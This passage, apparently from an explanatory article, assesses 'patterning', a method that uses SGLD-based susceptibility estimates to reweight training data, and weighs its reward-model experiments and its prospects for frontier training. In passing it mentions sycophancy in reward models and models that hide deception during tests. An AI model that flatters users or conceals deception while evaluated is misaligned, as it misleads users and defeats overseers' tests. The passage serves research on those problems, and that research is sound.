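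The same correction helps explain why patterning with 15 observables gave less weight to Magpie Ultra, a result the researchers found counterintuitive. The 22,624 pairs in this set look reasonable to a reader, but compared with the average pair, they lower the loss on Easy and raise it on Hard in all five domains, so they strengthen the bias. The scores therefore seem informative when averaged over thousands of pairs.

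None of this validates the absolute values. With α = 250 and β = 0.004, the first-order theory predicts that the Easy loss will rise by about 2 and the Hard loss will fall by about 2. Losses can't be negative, and a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69, so a fall of 2 is possible only if the model starts out confidently wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they worked far outside the range where the linear theory holds. They used the calculation only to choose a direction, and tuned the strength by looking at the results.

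A better test would be fairly easy to run. The matrix predicts how each of the 15 losses should respond to the weights computed from three observables. Comparing these predictions with the retrained models' results would show whether the method can forecast side effects, such as the one on harmless prompts, and whether it predicted that code would barely change. The researchers also used RM-Bench to define the observables, help choose the target and measure the improvement. They could instead have computed the weights from half of its prompts and measured the gain on the other half. RewardBench 2 was not a fully independent test either, because they consulted it when choosing targets.

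### What frontier training would add

Frontier models are far larger than 9 billion parameters, but size is only part of the difficulty. The reward model trained for one pass over a small dataset, starting from a model that could already read and compare responses. Pretraining starts from random weights and lasts much longer. Susceptibilities computed at the end of pretraining describe how the finished model would respond to small changes in the data, but they don't show how different data would have affected the model early on, when it was forming its basic structures. The bracket experiment changed the outcome of training from scratch, but it used tiny models and data that people had redesigned.

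In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data, so there is no fixed list of examples to weight. A developer could weight prompts or tasks instead, but changing those weights early in training would also change the responses the model learns from later, and the covariance formula leaves out this feedback.

The target would also be harder to specify. RM-Bench provides matched responses that differ in style, so the researchers could describe the bias with three numbers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that a simple intervention on a reward model's internal activations can reduce biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and position. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a preference for the style of particular models are harder to reduce this way. Patterning also needs an observable that captures the target behaviour, and nobody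 has a reliable benchmark for some of the behaviours that matter most, such as deception that a model hides during tests.

Finally, mistakes would be more serious with a frontier model. The researchers discovered the problem with harmless prompts only after retraining, and they found it because RM-Bench happened to include such prompts. They could then retrain five more times with corrected weights, but a developer can't repeat a frontier pretraining run like that. A fault that no benchmark covers could also reach users.

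### Should developers try it anyway?

One argument for going ahead is that developers already choose training data with little idea of how it will shape the model. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that most alignment methods work by changing the training data, and so affect the model's internal structure only indirectly. In their view, testing alone is not enough, because two models can perform equally well in training and testing but behave differently in new situations, so developers also need to understand how data shapes structure.

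Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use Watanabe's result to show how good data can still produce a bad model. If the intended solution's loss is 0.001 lower but its learning coefficient is 100 higher, the Bayesian posterior favors the simpler, unintended solution until 0.001n exceeds 100 log n, at about 1.4 million examples. They note that ordinary training doesn't necessarily follow the Bayesian posterior. They also consider the objections that a deeper understanding of how data shapes models may be unnecessary or out of reach, and reply that relying on a shallow, empirical understanding is unlikely to be safe for a powerful technology.

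This is a strong argument for research on the problem, but it provides little evidence about whether SGLD estimates are accurate enough to solve it. Several of the people making the argument also developed the estimates.

The practical case is that a developer could compute weights on a small member of a model family, check them by retraining that model, and then use them on a larger one. The transfer from 9 to 27 billion parameters supports this, but only over a factor of three in size and for fine-tuning on the same pairs. Transfer from 9 billion to 2 billion is less useful because it goes from a larger model to a smaller one.

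*Patterning* also argues that scoring should take less compute relative to training as models grow. With compute-optimal training, training compute grows with the square of model size, while the compute needed to score a fixed number of examples grows only in proportion to model size. But larger models also train on more data, and if the number of scored examples has to grow with the training set, scoring loses this advantage. Scoring a whole pretraining corpus is already infeasible. Wang and Murfet suggest training a separate model to predict the scores, or reweighting only during the critical periods when a structure forms, but they have not yet shown that either works at scale.

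There seems to be no public report of a frontier laboratory using SGLD-based estimates to choose its training data. Laboratories publish little about how they select data, so the lack of reports is weak evidence about what they do internally. The two published patterning studies share two authors, and nobody appears to have independently replicated either.

A laboratory would most reasonably start with reward-model data and other small fine-tuning datasets, where retraining takes little enough compute to check the result with several seeds and to test whether gradient similarity would have done as well. If it used the estimates to choose pretraining data for a frontier model, it currently could not check beforehand how accurate they were or what side effects the selection would have.
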